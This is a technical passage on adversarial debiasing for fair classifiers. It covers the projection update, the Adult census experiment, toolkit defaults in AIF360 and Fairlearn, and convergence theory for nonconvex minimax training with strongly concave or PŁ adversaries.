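The weight w₁ is the part of the classifier that reveals Z. The adversary's best response is u = w₁, which gives it no advantage only when w₁ = 0, so the best fair classifier is w = (0, 1). The plain update converges to w₁ = 1/(1 + α), which approaches zero as α grows but never reaches it.

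With the projection, h = (−u, 0), so the rule removes the whole first component of g. The weight w₁ then responds only to the adversary:

w₁ ← w₁ − η_w·α·u, u ← u − η_u·(u − w₁).

For any η_u up to 2, these two numbers converge to zero if α·η_w < 1, and w₂ converges to 1 if η_w is also below 2. The projected update thus reaches the best fair point with a finite α. If α·η_w > 1, the two players' updates overshoot by more each time and training diverges.

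However, the classifier can leave the fair point. If u is exactly zero, so is h, and the rule removes nothing, so the step is the full gradient g = (−1, 0), which moves w₁ away from fairness. Something similar can happen in a large model trained on minibatches. Near a fair classifier, h is small, so its direction in any one batch is mostly noise. The projection then removes a random component of g, and the rest can push the classifier back towards unfairness.

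### The Adult experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the Adult census data, with equalized odds as the goal and sex as the protected attribute. Their classifier was a logistic regression on all the columns, including sex, except for a census sampling weight. The adversary was even smaller. It first sharpens the score,

s = σ((1 + |c|)·σ⁻¹(ŷ)),

where σ⁻¹ converts the score back into a logit, and then predicts Z from a weighted sum of s, s·y and s·(1 − y) plus a constant. Its weights u are the scale c, the three weights in the sum and the constant.

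The scale lets the adversary use either the score or the yes-or-no decision. With 1 + |c| = 10, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.98 and a score of 0.4 becomes 0.02. The added 1 keeps the multiplier above zero. At zero, the adversary's output would not depend on ŷ, and its training might get stuck.

This adversary has no separate term for the label Y, so it can use Y only through the score. If the classifier gives everyone a score of zero, s is zero and the adversary cannot use Y, so its best loss is H(Z). If everyone has a score of 0.5, the adversary can reach the lower benchmark H(Z|Y). Both classifiers satisfy equalized odds, but the game favours the one that refuses everyone.

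With a fixed α, the algorithm had trouble with local minima, and the resulting models were often closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. Zhang and colleagues then set α = √t, where t counts the training steps, and found that the classifier learned to deceive the adversary much more easily. To avoid divergence, they also set η_w proportional to 1/t, so that α·η_w falls as 1/√t. In the small game above, a growing α with a fixed η_w would eventually break the condition α·η_w < 1, which suggests why η_w should shrink.

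They trained both models with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Adam weakens the case for the projection, because the weights no longer move along d. For example, let h = (3, 1) and d = (0.1, −0.5). A small step along −d raises L_A. But Adam's first step moves every weight by about η_w, whatever the size of its gradient, so the step is about η_w·(−1, 1), and L_A falls.

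The table compares the classifier trained with the adversary to the unconstrained one described earlier, on the same test records.

| | Women, without | Women, with | Men, without | Men, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| Share approved | 8.2% | 11.8% | 25.4% | 21.9% |

The gap in false positive rates fell from 6.7 points to 0.5, and the gap in false negative rates from 8.2 points to 1.1. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, compared with 76.4% for predicting a low income for everyone. The approval rates still differ by 10 points, which equalized odds permits.

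The classifier recognised 327 of the 590 women in the test set who earn over $50,000, up from 325. The false negative rates for men and women converged because the classifier missed 222 more high-earning men. The false positive rates converged because it wrongly classified 193 more women and 164 fewer men as high earners.

Zhang and colleagues report that neither remaining gap is statistically significant, with p-values of 0.25 for false positives and 0.62 for false negatives. The test for false negatives is weak because it includes only 590 women, and the data are compatible with a true gap anywhere from about 3 points against men to 5 points against women. The comparison also uses only one training run of each kind. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) cites recent work that found the Adult dataset inappropriate for benchmarking bias mitigation methods.

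### What Proposition 1 assumes

Propositions 2 and 3, on when the adversary's failure implies fairness, apply only once the adversary can gain nothing from Ŷ. Proposition 1 is meant to show that training ends in such a state. It has four assumptions:

- L_A is convex in u, concave in w and continuously differentiable.
- Some weights w₀ make the classifier give everyone the same output.
- Some adversary weights u₀ ignore Ŷ and are the best possible reply to w₀.
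- Training converges to some pair (w*, u*).

The conclusion is that L_A(w*, u*) = L_A(w*, u₀), so the adversary does no better than one that ignores the classifier. The proof is a chain of inequalities that ends where it began:

L_A(w*, u₀) ≥ L_A(w*, u*) ≥ L_A(w₀, u*) ≥ L_A(w₀, u₀) = L_A(w*, u₀).

The first inequality holds because the adversary has converged. If u₀ gave a lower loss, then by convexity the adversary could still lower its loss by moving towards u₀. The second holds because the classifier has converged. If w₀ gave the adversary a higher loss, then by concavity the classifier could still raise that loss by moving towards w₀. The third holds because u₀ is the best reply to w₀, and the final equality holds because u₀ does not use the classifier's output.

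The second inequality needs the projection. Without it, the update can converge to a point where g = αh and h is not zero. At that point the classifier could still increase the adversary's loss, but the drop in accuracy would offset the gain. The projected update can converge only where h is zero.

The small game with w₁ and w₂ satisfies all four assumptions, but realistic models do not. With a linear classifier and an adversary that outputs σ(u·r + b), the adversary's loss on a member of group 1 is log(1 + e^(−(u·r + b))). This is convex in r and therefore in w, but the proposition requires it to be concave in w. In the Adult experiment, L_A is not convex in u either, because the scale c sits inside a sigmoid. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the gap in a footnote and argue that no proof would work without assumptions of this kind.

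The proposition also assumes convergence rather than proving it. Zhang and colleagues say guaranteed convergence is harder to achieve in both theory and practice. They describe adversarial training as "often touchy" because wrong settings quickly make it diverge, and they leave how to stabilise it to future work.

### The version of Celis and Keswani

Celis and Keswani (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Learning for Fair Classification*, kept the projection and tried to supply the missing convergence proof. Their goal is demographic parity, and they measure it by the statistical rate, the lower group's approval rate divided by the higher group's. Their adversary is a logistic regression on the classifier's logit r and its square. They also add a penalty for unequal average logits, so the fairness objective becomes

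F(w,u) = −L_A(w,u) − (β/2)·(difference between the groups' average logits)²,

up to scaling, where β is a constant. They let α shrink as 1/√t, whereas Zhang and colleagues made it grow. They also added an accelerated variant, which uses momentum to converge in fewer steps.

During training, Celis and Keswani record the most accurate classifier whose statistical rate is at least a chosen threshold, rather than relying on the last step. In their experiments on Adult, and on versions of Adult with altered labels that correlate more strongly with sex, the projected update achieved much higher statistical rates than the plain one. Changing how fast α shrinks made little difference.

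Their main theorem states that, with exact gradients and a weight α = t^(−p) with p below 1/2, F comes within any ε of its maximum after a number of steps that grows as ε^(−1/(1−2p)). The theorem doesn't cover the schedule they used in the experiments, 1/√t, where p = 1/2. For that schedule, the same derivation gives a number of steps that grows exponentially in 1/ε.

A larger problem is that neither player in Celis and Keswani's game minimises F. The adversary correctly maximises F, but the classifier's update also adds α·∇_w F, and they define the target as the maximum of F over w and u together. Raising F is right for the penalty, since it brings the group averages together, but wrong for the term −L_A, because a classifier that raises −L_A makes the adversary's task easier.

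The maximum of F can therefore be an unfair classifier. In the earlier example of a classifier that defeats a linear adversary, everyone in group 0 scores 0.5, and group 1 splits evenly between 0.2 and 0.8. The average logits are equal, so the penalty is zero. The squared logit identifies everyone's group, so an adversary that uses it can bring L_A arbitrarily close to zero. F is then almost at its upper limit, although the classifier treats the two groups very differently. Reversing the sign of −L_A in the classifier's update would restore a min-max game, but the proof would fail because it needs both players' steps to raise F. The experimental gains may come largely from the penalty, which doesn't depend on the adversary.

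Two of the theorem's assumptions also fail for the paper's own model. The proof requires F to be jointly concave in w and u. When w and u are single weights, the logistic loss contains log(1 + e^(−uw)), which is neither convex nor concave near u = w = 0. The proof also assumes that |∇L_P| and |∇_w F| are within a constant factor G of each other everywhere. One gradient can then be zero only where the other is, so a classifier can be at a fairness optimum only if it is also at an accuracy optimum, which rules out the conflict between fairness and accuracy that the method is meant to manage.

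A second theorem puts a lower bound on the "price of fairness", the extra prediction loss that the method must incur. The proof derives an inequality for how fast the excess loss R falls, R(t+1) − R(t) ≤ −k·R(t)² for some constant k, and then solves it as if it were an equation. But the inequality implies only that R is at most the solution, so it cannot give a lower bound. The price is zero when the most accurate classifier is already fair.

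For the accelerated variant, Celis and Keswani bound the gap between each objective and its optimum, but each bound contains a term that does not shrink with more training. Let R be the largest distance from the optimum, and let G_P and G_F bound the gradients of L_P and F. The terms are 2R·G_F for the prediction loss and 2R·G_P/α for F. Bounded gradients alone guarantee gaps of at most R·G_P and R·G_F, and both bounds can improve on this only if α is above 4. In the theorem, α is the larger of 1/L₁ and 1/L₂, where L₁ and L₂ are the smoothness constants of the two objectives, so L₁ or L₂ would have to be below 1/4. L₁ cannot be, because their prediction loss includes the term ½|w|².

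### Defaults in AIF360 and Fairlearn

Most people who use adversarial debiasing run someone else's code. *AI Fairness 360* (2018) introduced AIF360, IBM's open-source toolkit, to help bring fairness research into industrial use. Fairlearn, another open-source toolkit, implements the same projection rule and explains the method in its user guide, *Adversarial Mitigation*. The two toolkits' default settings differ from each other and from those of the 2018 experiment.

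| | Zhang and colleagues, Adult | AIF360 | Fairlearn 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | logistic regression | one hidden layer, 200 units | no hidden layer |
| Adversary receives | score and label | score and label | score |
| Fairness weight α | √t | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Classifier step size | shrinks as 1/t | starts at 0.001, decays in stages | 0.001 |
| Passes over the data | – | 50 | 1 |

AIF360 uses the small adversary from the Adult experiment and trains it with the same Adam step size as the classifier, so the nominal step-size ratio ρ is 1. With batches of 128 records and the roughly 32,500 training records in Adult, the default run takes about 12,700 steps, and the step size falls from 0.001 to about 0.0004. The program draws records with replacement, so each pass leaves out about 37% of them. The toolkit's scikit-learn version also sets the weight to 0.1 by default, and it uses the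 schedule α = √t only if the user sets the weight to None.

In version 0.2.3, the AIF360 code projects the gradient separately for each block of weights instead of all at once, which removes more of the prediction gradient. For example, if the prediction gradient is (2, 0) and the adversary's gradient is (1, 1), a single projection leaves (1, −1), but projecting each weight separately leaves (0, 0).

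This happens to the classifier's output bias, the constant that the network adds to its output. The bias forms a block by itself, so the projection cancels its whole prediction gradient, and only the adversary's term moves it. Because Adam rescales each weight's gradient, the factor 0.1 makes almost no difference there either.

The documentation is also unclear about which kind of fairness the code is meant to achieve. The code gives the adversary the true label, so it trains for equalized odds. But AIF360's description says the predictions carry no group information that the adversary could exploit, which suggests demographic parity. Defrance and colleagues describe the method that way in their information sheet on the toolkit, and Orange Data Mining, a program that builds on AIF360, also links it to parity metrics. A lender who wants demographic parity, meaning equal approval rates across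 groups, would have to change the code.

A first attempt can go badly. The opening example in Fairlearn's user guide trains a classifier for demographic parity on the Adult dataset, but the classifier predicts an income above $50,000 for 2% of women and 52% of men. This 49-point gap is almost three times that of the logistic regression Zhang and colleagues trained without a fairness constraint.

The guide mentions three common failures. In mode collapse, the classifier gives everyone the same prediction, which the guide calls a real problem on the Adult dataset. Training can also diverge, or the gradients can vanish if the adversary becomes too good. The guide recommends slow training, a single hidden layer and regular checks on validation data. The Alan Turing Institute's *Adversarial Debiasing* page also warns that training can be unstable and that the method has no formal guarantee of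 eliminating bias.

A tuned example in the guide sets α to 0.3·√t, reduces the step size during training, and checks the classifier every 50 steps. Training stops once the gap is below 3 points, the accuracy is above 80% and the classifier has not collapsed. The resulting classifier overshoots, predicting a high income for 26% of women and 13% of men. Fairlearn's *AdversarialFairness Fine Tuning* runs nearly the same code, but its classifier predicts a high income for 7% of women and 10% of men, with an accuracy of 80.6%. That run met the stopping rule after 150 steps, before completing one pass through the training data.

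## Smoothness, strong concavity and stationary points

Lin and colleagues proved their 2020 convergence result for SGDA under four assumptions about f and its gradients. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2025), in *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization*, simplified the proof and kept the assumptions. A game with one weight per player helps to show what each of them does:

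f(w,u) = w·u − (μ/2)·u², with −1 ≤ u ≤ 1.

Setting μ = 1 gives the adversary's term in the small game of the previous section (with α = 1), apart from the limits on u. A smaller μ makes the adversary's problem flatter.

### The four assumptions

Smoothness requires a constant ℓ such that, for any two points (w,u) and (w′,u′),

‖∇f(w,u) − ∇f(w′,u′)‖ ≤ ℓ·‖(w,u) − (w′,u′)‖.

Here ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, and ∇f contains the slopes for both players' weights. If the two players together move a distance s, the gradient changes by at most ℓs, so the old gradient is still roughly right after a short step. This bound fails for functions with corners. On |w|, gradient descent with a fixed step size eventually jumps back and forth across zero, because the slope is 1 or −1 however close w is to the minimum. Networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative inputs with zero, have such corners.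 In 2025 Lin and colleagues showed that a version of SGDA still works on many functions with corners, but the gradient complexity rises from order ε⁻⁴ to about ε⁻⁶, and using exact gradients instead of noisy ones does not improve the order.

Smoothness can also fail when the loss has no corners. If the adversary is a = σ(u·r + b), where r is the classifier's logit, the curvature of its log loss in u is r²·a(1 − a), or r²/4 when a = ½. Since r can grow without limit as w grows, no single ℓ bounds the curvature everywhere. An adversary that receives the score ŷ avoids this problem if its own weights are bounded, because ŷ never exceeds 1. Gao and Liu (2026), in *An Efficient Stochastic First-Order Algorithm for Nonconvex–Strongly Concave Minimax Optimization*, replace ℓ-smoothness with a weaker condition, and their algorithm still needs only about ε⁻⁴ stochastic gradients. It differs from SGDA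 in the classifier's step, which uses momentum and a normalised gradient.

Strong concavity concerns only the adversary's weights. For every w and any u and u′,

f(w,u′) ≤ f(w,u) + ∇_u f(w,u)·(u′ − u) − (μ/2)·‖u′ − u‖².

As a function of u, f lies below each of its tangent planes by a gap that grows at least quadratically with distance from the point of tangency. In the small game, the curvature in u is exactly −μ. The condition number κ = ℓ/μ is at least 1, because ℓ limits the curvature in every direction, including the adversary's. Without concavity in u, gradient ascent can stop at a local peak well below Φ(w). Lin and colleagues cite a proof that, for general smooth games, deciding whether an approximate min-max point exists is NP-hard.

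The set U of allowed adversary weights must be convex and bounded. Convex means that any point on the line segment between two allowed settings is also allowed, and bounded means that no two allowed settings are more than some distance D apart. After each ascent step, the algorithm moves u to the nearest point of U. The training loop in the previous section does not include this step.

The convexity of the adversary's set matters even when f is strongly concave. If the adversary in the small game could choose only u = −1 or u = 1, it would pick the sign of w, and Φ(w) = |w| − μ/2 would have a corner at zero. Boundedness matters most when μ = 0, since an unlimited u would make Φ infinite for every w except zero. When μ is positive, the maximum exists even if the set is unbounded. Lin and colleagues call boundedness a matter of convenience in this case, and use the diameter D only to limit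 how far the adversary starts from its best reply.

The last assumption is the one about single-sample gradients from the background section. If G(w,u;ξ) is the gradient from one random example ξ, it reads

E[G(w,u;ξ)] = ∇f(w,u) and E‖G(w,u;ξ) − ∇f(w,u)‖² ≤ σ².

If the estimates of the classifier's gradient had a constant bias b, descent would settle where the true gradient is −b, and more training would not bring the gradient's norm below ‖b‖. The projection rule of Zhang and colleagues has a similar bias, though not a constant one. If the variance of the estimates were unbounded, a batch size that was adequate at one point could be far too small at another.

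The rate also depends on how far Φ can fall from its starting value, so Φ needs a lower bound. Louppe and colleagues derived a bound that works for debiasing. Lin and colleagues point out that f itself need not have a lower bound. In the small game with μ = 0, f = w·u can be arbitrarily negative, but Φ(w) = |w| is never below zero.

### The best reply and the shape of Φ

Write u*(w) for the adversary's best reply to w. Under these assumptions Lin and colleagues prove three facts:

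- The best reply is unique and κ-Lipschitz, meaning that ‖u*(w₁) − u*(w₂)‖ ≤ κ·‖w₁ − w₂‖.
- The gradient of the primal function is ∇Φ(w) = ∇_w f(w,u*(w)).
- Φ is smooth with constant (1 + κ)ℓ.

The proof has four steps.

1. Uniqueness. Suppose two different settings were both best. Their midpoint belongs to U because U is convex, and strong concavity makes f higher there by at least (μ/8) times their squared distance. That contradicts the assumption that they were best.

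2. The Lipschitz bound. Let u₁ = u*(w₁) and u₂ = u*(w₂). At a maximum no allowed direction leads uphill, so (u₂ − u₁)·∇_u f(w₁,u₁) ≤ 0 and (u₁ − u₂)·∇_u f(w₂,u₂) ≤ 0. Strong concavity at w₁ gives

 (u₂ − u₁)·[∇_u f(w₁,u₂) − ∇_u f(w₁,u₁)] ≤ −μ‖u₂ − u₁‖².

 Adding the three inequalities and rearranging leaves

 μ‖u₂ − u₁‖² ≤ (u₂ − u₁)·[∇_u f(w₂,u₂) − ∇_u f(w₁,u₂)] ≤ ‖u₂ − u₁‖·ℓ‖w₂ − w₁‖,

 where the last part uses smoothness. Dividing by μ‖u₂ − u₁‖ gives the bound.

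3. The gradient. Move the classifier from w to w + h. The old reply u*(w) is still allowed, so Φ rises by at least f(w + h, u*(w)) − f(w, u*(w)). The new reply was already allowed before the move, so Φ rises by at most f(w + h, u*(w + h)) − f(w, u*(w + h)). By smoothness and step 2, both limits equal ∇_w f(w,u*(w))·h up to an error of order ‖h‖². Lin and colleagues take this step from a classical result, Danskin's theorem.

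4. Smoothness of Φ. By step 3, the change in ∇Φ between w₁ and w₂ is the change in ∇_w f between (w₁,u₁) and (w₂,u₂). This is at most ℓ(‖w₁ − w₂‖ + ‖u₁ − u₂‖), which step 2 limits to (1 + κ)ℓ‖w₁ − w₂‖.

The 2025 paper states the constant as 2κℓ, which is slightly larger.

Step 3 makes SGDA workable. ∇Φ needs no extra term for how the best reply shifts with w, because f is flat in u at its maximum (or, at the edge of U, because u is not allowed to move further). When the adversary plays its best reply, we can therefore compute the classifier's gradient with the adversary's weights held fixed.

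In the small game with μ = 0.1, the best reply is 10w as long as |w| is at most 0.1, and Φ(w) = 5w². Here ℓ is about 1.05 and κ about 10.5. The best reply moves 10 times as fast as w, and the curvature of Φ is 10. The lemma's limits of 10.5 and 12.1 are close to these actual values. A flatter adversary's problem makes the best reply move faster and Φ bend more sharply, so the convergence proof has to make the classifier move slowly.

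### When the best reply is not unique

An adversary with redundant weights can't be strongly concave. Suppose its objective depends only on the sum of two weights:

f(w,u) = w·(u₁ + u₂) − (μ/2)·(u₁ + u₂)².

Raising u₁ and lowering u₂ by the same amount changes nothing, so without limits on the weights every pair with u₁ + u₂ = w/μ is a best reply. This function does satisfy the weaker Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition:

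‖∇_u f(w,u)‖² ≥ 2μ·[Φ(w) − f(w,u)].

The condition rules out local maxima below the global maximum, because the adversary's gradient can vanish only where f has reached Φ(w). The function need not be concave. *Faster Single-loop Algorithms for Minimax Optimization without Strong Concavity* (Yang, Orvieto and colleagues, 2021) cites work showing that the condition holds for some heavily overparameterized neural networks.

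Φ remains smooth, as *Solving a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods* (Nouiehed, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2019) showed for an adversary with unconstrained weights. Let u₁ now be a vector of weights that is a best reply to w₁, and change the classifier to w₂. The adversary's gradient at u₁ was zero under w₁, so by smoothness its norm under w₂ is at most ℓ‖w₁ − w₂‖. The PŁ condition then limits the shortfall Φ(w₂) − f(w₂,u₁) to ℓ²‖w₁ − w₂‖²/(2μ). It also implies that a point at distance d from the nearest best reply has a shortfall of at least μd²/2. Together these bounds give d ≤ κ‖w₁ − w₂‖, so w₂ always has a best reply close to u₁.

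Nouiehed and colleagues then prove that ∇_w f has the same value at every best reply. In the example, that value is u₁ + u₂ = w/μ. The formula for ∇Φ therefore holds for any best reply, and Φ is again (1 + κ)ℓ-smooth. The paper states a bound on d that is half as large, which can't be right, because in the small game without constraints on u, the best reply w/μ moves twice as fast as that bound allows.

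### When Φ has corners

If f is concave in u but not strongly so, the best reply can jump. With μ = 0 the small game becomes f = w·u, and the best reply is the sign of w. At w = 0 every u is a best reply, and each gives the classifier a different slope, from −1 to 1, so Φ(w) = |w| has no gradient there.

The corners of Φ can only open upwards, as in |w|. Because f is smooth, f + (ℓ/2)‖w‖² is convex in w for each fixed u. Its maximum over u is Φ + (ℓ/2)‖w‖², which is therefore also convex. A function Φ with this property is called weakly convex.

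A small slope is no longer a sensible target. On |w|, the point w = 0.000001 has slope 1, so only the exact minimum counts as ε-stationary for any ε below 1. Theorists instead use the Moreau envelope, a smoothed copy of Φ:

E(w) = min over w′ of [Φ(w′) + ℓ‖w′ − w‖²].

If w̄ is the minimising w′, then ∇E(w) = 2ℓ(w − w̄). A point w is ε-stationary if ‖∇E(w)‖ ≤ ε. Such a point lies within ε/(2ℓ) of w̄, where Φ has a slope of at most ε. At a corner, any slope between those on the two sides counts. For Φ(w) = |w| and ℓ = 1, the envelope is w² when |w| is at most ½ and |w| − ¼ beyond that. At w = 0.01, ∇E = 0.02, so the point is 0.02-stationary.

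*Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (2026) describes this measure as standard. But it is more lenient than ∇Φ even where Φ is smooth. In the small game with μ = 0.1, the slope of Φ at w = 0.01 is 0.1, while the slope of the envelope is 0.017. In general the two can differ by a factor of order κ. *Tight Lower Bounds for Stochastic Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* (2026) shows that they agree up to a constant independent of κ on the particular hard functions used in its proofs.

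Lin and colleagues prove that SGDA reaches an ε-stationary point of this kind with O(ε⁻⁸) single-sample gradients, or O(ε⁻⁶) exact ones, if ‖∇_w f‖ is also at most some constant L. With single-sample gradients, making ε ten times smaller multiplies the bound on computation by 10⁸, compared with 10⁴ under strong concavity.

The exponent comes from the adversary's difficulty in keeping up. Since the best reply can jump, the distance to it is no longer a useful measure of the adversary's error. Lin and colleagues track the shortfall Φ(w) − f(w,u) instead. One classifier step changes Φ by at most about η_w·L², so over a block of B steps the adversary faces nearly the same problem. Up to constants, and apart from a starting term that fades, its average shortfall is at most

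η_w·B·L² + D²/(B·η_u) + η_u·σ².

These terms are the drift of the problem within a block, the error from catching up after each block begins, and the noise. The best choice of B reduces the first two to about L·D·√(η_w/η_u). For the envelope's gradient to reach ε, the average shortfall must be of order ε²/ℓ. The noise term then requires η_u to be of order ε², and the combined first two terms require η_w/η_u to be of order ε⁴, so η_w is of order ε⁶. The number of steps is of order 1/(η_w·ε²), or ε⁻⁸. With exact gradients, η_u can stay constant, so η_w is of order ε⁴ and the number of steps is of order ε⁻⁶. In both cases the step-size ratio ρ grows as ε⁻⁴.

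Nouiehed and colleagues avoid the corners by subtracting a small penalty, (λ/2)‖u − ū‖² for some fixed ū, from the objective, which makes it λ-strongly concave. With ū = 0, this turns f = w·u into the small game with μ = λ. They tested the penalty by training a classifier of clothing images to minimize the largest of its losses on three categories. Over 50 runs with minibatches, the worst category averaged 734 correct out of 1,000 with the penalty, 712 without it, and 683 under ordinary training. The gain from the penalty was modest relative to the standard deviation between runs, which was around 25 images.

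### Stationary for the classifier or for both players

Many papers measure convergence by the gradient of f instead of the gradient of Φ. A pair (w,u) is ε-stationary if ‖∇_w f‖ and ‖∇_u f‖ are both at most ε, so neither player can gain much from a small move. When u is constrained to U, the adversary's condition becomes ‖u⁺ − u‖ ≤ ε/ℓ, where u⁺ is u after one ascent step of size 1/ℓ and projection back onto U. Lin and colleagues (2025) also evaluate the classifier's gradient at u⁺, which fixes an error that other researchers found in a 2020 proof.

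This notion is easier to check, because nobody has to find the best adversary, but it is weaker. Take the small game with μ = 0.1 at w = 0.01 and u = 0. The classifier's slope is u = 0 and the adversary's is w − μu = 0.01, so the pair is 0.01-stationary. The slope of Φ at this w is 0.1, ten times as large. The adversary's objective is so flat that a small gradient does not mean a nearly optimal adversary. In general, if the adversary's weights have no limits,

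‖∇Φ(w)‖ ≤ ‖∇_w f(w,u)‖ + ℓ‖u − u*(w)‖ ≤ ‖∇_w f(w,u)‖ + κ‖∇_u f(w,u)‖.

For a debiased classifier, an adversary that has nearly stopped learning can therefore look the same as one that has nothing left to learn.

In the other direction, converting a w with small ∇Φ only requires finding a good adversary by gradient ascent in u. The table gives the computation needed to convert in each direction, omitting constants and, for the PŁ stochastic counts, logarithms. In the bottom row, stationarity of Φ means that its Moreau envelope has a small gradient.

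| Adversary's problem | From Φ to f: extra gradients | From f to Φ: accuracy needed | From f to Φ: extra gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| strongly concave (Lin and colleagues) | κ·log(1/ε) exact, or ε⁻² stochastic | ε/κ for both players | none |
| PŁ (Yang and colleagues) | κ·log(κε′/ε) exact, or κ + κ³σ²ε⁻² stochastic | ε for the classifier, ε/√κ for the adversary | κ·log κ exact, or κ + κ⁵σ²ε⁻² stochastic |
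| merely concave (Lin and colleagues) | ε⁻² exact, or ε⁻⁴ stochastic | ε²/max(1, ℓD) for both players | none |

Here ε′ is the size of the adversary's gradient before the conversion. Yang and colleagues can accept a less accurate adversary because they then start from the pair (w̃,u) and approximately solve the game with ℓ‖w − w̃‖² added to the objective, which makes it strongly convex in w. They keep the nearby classifier that results.

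Converting a bound on ∇f into one on ∇Φ or the envelope gradient changes how algorithms compare. Nouiehed and colleagues train the adversary for several steps per classifier step, and under the PŁ condition their method needs about κ²ε⁻² exact gradients to make ∇f small. Yang and colleagues convert this to κ³ε⁻² for ∇Φ, while the 2020 paper by Lin and colleagues, which requires accuracy ε/κ in ∇f, lists κ⁴ε⁻². In the merely concave case, the method of Nouiehed and colleagues needs about ε⁻³·⁵ exact gradients for ∇f, but a small envelope gradient requires accuracy ε² in ∇f, which raises the count to ε⁻⁷, compared with ε⁻⁶ for plain descent-ascent. *Single-Loop Stochastic Projected Damped Extragradient Methods for Nonconvex–(Strongly) Concave Minimax Optimization* (2026) avoids the conversion by proving separate bounds for the two measures.

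## Which adversaries are strongly concave

The ε⁻⁴ rate for SGDA requires f to be strongly concave in u, with the same constant μ for every w. In adversarial debiasing, f depends on u only through −α·L_A, so μ depends on how sharply the adversary's loss curves upwards. None of the commonly used adversaries meets this requirement without modification.

### Logistic regression

Let v be the list of the adversary's inputs, including a constant 1, and let a = σ(u·v) be its estimate that Z = 1. The matrix of second derivatives of the log loss (the Hessian) is

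∇²_u L_A = average over people of a(1 − a)·v vᵀ.

The second derivative of f along a unit direction d is therefore −α times the average of a(1 − a)(d·v)². This average is never negative, so f is always concave in u. Strong concavity requires the average to stay above a fixed positive number for every unit direction d and every classifier.

Suppose the adversary receives the score and the constant, so v = (ŷ, 1), and let m be the average score. Along the direction (1, −m), scaled to length 1, d·v is (ŷ − m)/√(1 + m²). Since a(1 − a) is at most 1/4,

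μ ≤ α·Var(ŷ)/(4(1 + m²)).

The curvature vanishes as the variation in the scores goes to zero. If everyone has the score m, the adversary can raise its weight on the score by 1 and lower its intercept by m without changing its predictions. A logistic regression classifier whose weights start at zero begins training at such a point, and mode collapse leads back to one. If the classifier can give everyone the same output, as Proposition 1 of Zhang and colleagues assumes, no positive strong-concavity constant μ holds for every w.

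The factor a(1 − a) causes a milder problem. It is 1/4 when a = 1/2, but only 0.0066 when u·v = 5. Bounding the size of u keeps the factor away from zero. Without a bound, the adversary has no best reply to a classifier whose scores separate the two groups perfectly, because the adversary's loss keeps falling as u grows.

### Adding a ridge term

The standard fix is to subtract a ridge term, (μ₀/2)‖u‖², from f, which makes f μ₀-strongly concave in u. Nouiehed and colleagues used a similar penalty. If the adversary's weights have norm at most R, the ridge term lowers Φ by at most μ₀R²/2.

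In practice the change is often much smaller. For the 30%/10% lender, the best reply of a logistic adversary that sees the decisions has a weight of −1.35 on approval and a constant of 0.25. With μ₀ = 0.0002, the ridge lowers Φ by at most 0.0002, while the fairness penalty is 0.016 if α = 0.5.

Liu and Luo (2021), in *Quasi-Newton Methods for Saddle Point Problems and Beyond*, used a debiasing game with a ridge of this size to test their algorithms on three datasets, including Adult. The classifier is a logistic regression with logit r, and the adversary has a single weight u, which multiplies r. With Z coded as 1 or −1, the objective is

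f(w,u) = L_P(w) − 0.5·average of log(1 + e^(−Z·u·r)) + 10⁻⁴·‖w‖² − 10⁻⁴·u².

The curvature in u is 0.5 times the average of a(1 − a)r², plus 0.0002 from the ridge penalty. If the logits have an average square of 1 and the adversary's predictions are close to 0.5, the total is about 0.125. At w = 0 every logit is zero, so the curvature is only 0.0002.

If ℓ were 1, κ would be about 8 in the first case and 5,000 in the second. Lin and colleagues proved a bound for large-batch SGDA that grows as κ³ε⁻⁴. With κ = 5,000, ε = 0.1 and every other constant set to 1, the bound is 1.25 × 10¹⁵ single-sample gradients, or about 38 billion passes over the Adult training data, which is too large to be useful for a real training run.

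Liu and Luo's own methods depend less on κ because they estimate the curvature as they run. The proofs also assume strong convexity in w and a starting point near the solution, so Liu and Luo first run the extragradient algorithm to get close.

Adding a ridge also changes the game, so the fast rate for a fixed ridge applies to the modified game. Reaching an ε-stationary point of the original game, as measured by the Moreau envelope, requires μ₀ to shrink with ε. If the ridge changes Φ by at most δ everywhere, it changes the gradient of the envelope by at most √(8ℓδ). Keeping this change below ε requires δ ≤ ε²/(8ℓ), which the ridge guarantees only if μ₀ ≤ ε²/(4ℓR²). This makes κ grow as ε⁻², so the complexity bound κ³ε⁻⁴ becomes ε⁻¹⁰, which is worse than the ε⁻⁸ that Lin and colleagues proved for the concave game without a ridge.

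### The 2018 adversary

The adversary that Zhang and colleagues used on Adult violates the assumptions in several ways. It is a weighted sum of s, s·y and s·(1 − y), where s = σ((1 + |c|)·σ⁻¹(ŷ)) is the sharpened score.

The absolute value gives f a corner at c = 0, so f is not smooth there unless its slope in |c| is zero at that point.

Concavity fails because c and −c give the same adversary. A concave function symmetric around zero has its maximum at zero, so f could be concave in c only if sharpening the score never helped the adversary. Wherever sharpening does help, f rises in both directions from c = 0 and forms a V. No ridge penalty, however large, can make f concave, because the V has infinite upward curvature at its tip.

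The weights are also redundant, because s = s·y + s·(1 − y) for everyone. Raising the weight on s by 1 and lowering the other two by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so f has no curvature in that direction for any classifier.

Even the weaker PŁ condition fails. Suppose every score is either 0.6 or 0.9, and 0.9 is more common in group 1. With 1 + |c| = 50, both scores become 1 to within two parts in a billion. The adversary can no longer distinguish them, so all its gradients are nearly zero once its constant matches the group shares. With c = 0 it could distinguish them and reach a lower loss, so it is still far from the maximum, where the PŁ condition does not allow a nearly zero gradient.

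Developers could fix c in advance, drop one of the redundant weights and add a ridge penalty. The adversary would then be a logistic regression with bounded inputs, and f would be strongly concave in u.

### Neural networks

If the adversary has a hidden layer, f is not concave in u in general. Swapping two hidden units, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes u but not the output, so if one arrangement is a best reply, the other is too. If f were concave in u, the midpoint between them would also be a best reply. But at the midpoint the two units are identical, so a single unit could replace them. So f can't be concave if the best reply needs both units.

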